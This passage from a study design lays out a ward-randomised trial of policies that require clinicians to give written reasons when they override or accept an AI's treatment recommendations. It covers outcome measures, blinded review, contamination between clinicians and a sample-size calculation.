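The main result should be a patient outcome, such as death within 30 days, counted for every patient the model made a recommendation for. Comparing only patients whose clinicians overrode the advice would be misleading, because the policy changes which recommendations clinicians override. Reviewers who don't know the ward's policy should judge a random sample of agreements and either all the disagreements or a random sample of them. They shouldn't see the written reasons at first, since those would reveal the policy.

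| Compared with voluntary wards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrong overrides, no more wrong acceptances | The rule makes clinicians more selective |
| Fewer wrong overrides, more wrong acceptances | The rule pushes clinicians to agree |
| Fewer mistakes of both kinds, but only under the symmetric rule | Writing prompts a check, and asking for reasons in one direction wastes that benefit |
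| Same decisions and outcomes, more time | The rule is paperwork |

The researchers would use software logs to measure the time clinicians spend on the prompts and the chart, then add the hours spent reading their reasons for not following the AI. They would check a sample of those reasons against laboratory results, earlier prescriptions and any promised follow-up. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if patients come to harm.

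Randomising individual clinicians would be cheaper but would make the policies harder to compare. Clinicians on a ward share patients, so one patient could be treated under all three policies in a day. A doctor in the voluntary group would read colleagues' reasons in the chart, hear them discussed on ward rounds and perhaps start to prescribe as those colleagues do. If the rule cut wrong overrides by ten percentage points, but colleagues' influence cut them by three points in the voluntary group, the measured difference would be only seven points. Trainees who rotate between wards could cause the same problem, so wards that share staff should be assigned to the same policy.

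Randomising wards instead of individual patients requires a larger trial, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. To adjust for this, statisticians multiply the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. Suppose 10 per cent of patients die under voluntary use and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 8 per cent. They would need about 3,200 patients in each group if outcomes were independent. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so they would need about 9,600 in each group, or nearly 290 wards across the three groups. That would take many hospitals, but it may be feasible, since INSPIRE recruited 59.

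After a year, the researchers could end the requirement in half of the wards that had it and follow all of them for another year. If wrong overrides returned only where the requirement had ended, hospitals would know that giving it an expiry date leads to more wrong overrides.
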